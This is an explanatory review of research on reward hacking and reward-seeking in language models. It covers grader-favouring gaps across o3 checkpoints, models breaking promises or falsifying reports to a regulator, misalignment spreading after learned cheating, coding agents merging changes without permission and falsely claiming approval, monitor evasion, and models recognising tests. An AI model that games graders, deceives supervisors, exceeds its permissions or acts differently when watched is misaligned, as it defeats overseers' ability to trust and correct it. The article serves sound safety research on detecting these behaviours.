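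Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. They also tested conflicts between users, developers and an invented EU regulation, where the gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

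Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the job without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The paper reports the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise.

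| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The middle column shows how a low rate can mislead. If developers had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, they would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and concluded that training had made the model more honest. Over the same period, the rate among models with the opposite belief more than doubled. The late checkpoint often made this choice explicitly in its chain of thought, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught some of these cases. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model faced penalties unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

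### How far to trust the reward-seeking measure

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose tendencies they already partly knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. Its average grader gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which of the three each version favoured.

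These checks used coding style choices, so they support the honesty results only indirectly. Whether a model builds a list the way an authority prefers may have little to do with whether it would break a promise to please that authority.

The biggest limitation is that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they weren't the models OpenAI released. Safety training might have reduced the gap. It might also have taught the model that graders reward good behaviour, without reducing its tendency to follow them. Højmark and colleagues warn about this possibility because an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can act identically while being graded. To find out, they would need to measure the gap before and after safety training.

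Another possible explanation for the trend is that a model with more reinforcement learning absorbs claims about graders more easily because it has more experience of being graded. Its gap would then grow even if the model were no more inclined to please the grader. The flat gaps for other authorities suggest that the late checkpoints didn't absorb the documents more easily in general, but they don't rule out an effect specific to graders. The trend also comes from one training run of one model.

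A large gap also doesn't prove that a model hacks, since a reward-seeking model may work honestly when its grader is good. A model may also hack without showing a large gap, if it has only learned to skip difficult tests and doesn't think about what its grader rewards. The measure is most useful for identifying models whose good behaviour may depend on who they think is grading them.

Anthropic's models show some signs of similar tendencies. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In the Opus 4.8 report, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training attempts. The Fable 5 report found that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. Neither result measures whether the model would side with a grader against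 its developers.

### Why hacks missed in training matter

A model that learns to cheat in training may go on to do worse things elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic researchers let a model learn to hack coding tasks through reinforcement learning and gave it six other tests of misaligned behaviour. Its misalignment scores on all six began to rise at about the point when successful hacks passed 2% of training attempts. The scores didn't rise in a comparison run that penalized hacking on the same tasks.

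The comparison run shows why detection matters. The penalty worked because the researchers knew which behaviour to punish, whereas a monitor that missed the hacks would have let training reward them. But the result doesn't show that a 2% hacking rate is enough to cause broad misalignment, because hacking kept spreading as the misalignment scores rose. The researchers had also made hacks easier to find by training the model on documents about them, though they got similar results when they used prompts instead.

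A separate experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on examples of reward hacking that did little harm. Their rate of successful hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training on tasks with no oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The tasks were all synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned a pattern that would carry over less easily to real work.

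According to Faisal's summary of further Anthropic research published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. All of this work concerns models that had already learned to cheat, so it shows that the behaviour can spread, but not how often it does when developers miss only a few hacks.

A low cheating rate in a finished model is incomplete evidence of safety, because later training may have taught the model to avoid the hacks that developers test for without removing other effects of having learned them. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Such tests should help with that kind of incident, but future models may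 also learn to recognise them.

### Better conduct or better recognition?

Both explanations probably contribute to the low rates. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in peralice's honeypot even without the added line, which is some evidence of better conduct. The further drop with the line present is evidence that recognition matters too, at least in that honeypot. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% is harder to interpret, because peralice's comparison covered only two Claude models. The o3 results show that OpenAI's training has produced models that adapt to a grader, but those results came from a much older model, before its safety training.

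Records of ordinary work are useful because a model has less reason to suspect a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe attempts to evade monitoring and severe overclaiming in about 2% of real coding sessions. Agents merged changes without permission and falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The low rate supports the optimistic view, but it leaves out anything the researchers couldn't recognise in the records. The study also predates the newest models.

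Realistic tests can combine the advantages of ordinary work and a planted opportunity to misbehave. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, placed coding tasks in Google's codebases for alignment research. Gemini models showed low rates of evaluation awareness and didn't scheme without prompting, though they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged independence or gave them a hidden goal. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim, so this result is only weak evidence about ordinary reward hacking, and Gemini models had some of the higher cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests. The same approach could still work for reward hacking if researchers planted flaws in the tests or scoring scripts of a real project.

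The most informative experiment would give models the same opportunities to cheat in three settings: realistic work, an obvious test of honesty, and an obvious test of ability. Planted hacks like Efroni's would reduce reliance on a judge, and tools that read internal activity could estimate how often the model suspected a test. Researchers could also try to suppress that suspicion by steering the model's activations, after checking that this didn't affect its behaviour in other ways. If models had become more honest, cheating would fall by about the same amount in all three settings. If they had become better at recognising tests, cheating would fall mainly in the obvious test of honesty, and would return when researchers suppressed the suspicion.

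Such an experiment would need many runs in which the model didn't suspect a test. If nobody detects a hack in 300 independent runs, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If the model is unsuspecting in only 4% of runs, researchers would need about 7,500 runs to collect 300 usable ones. Making the tests more realistic would therefore be much more efficient than running more of them.
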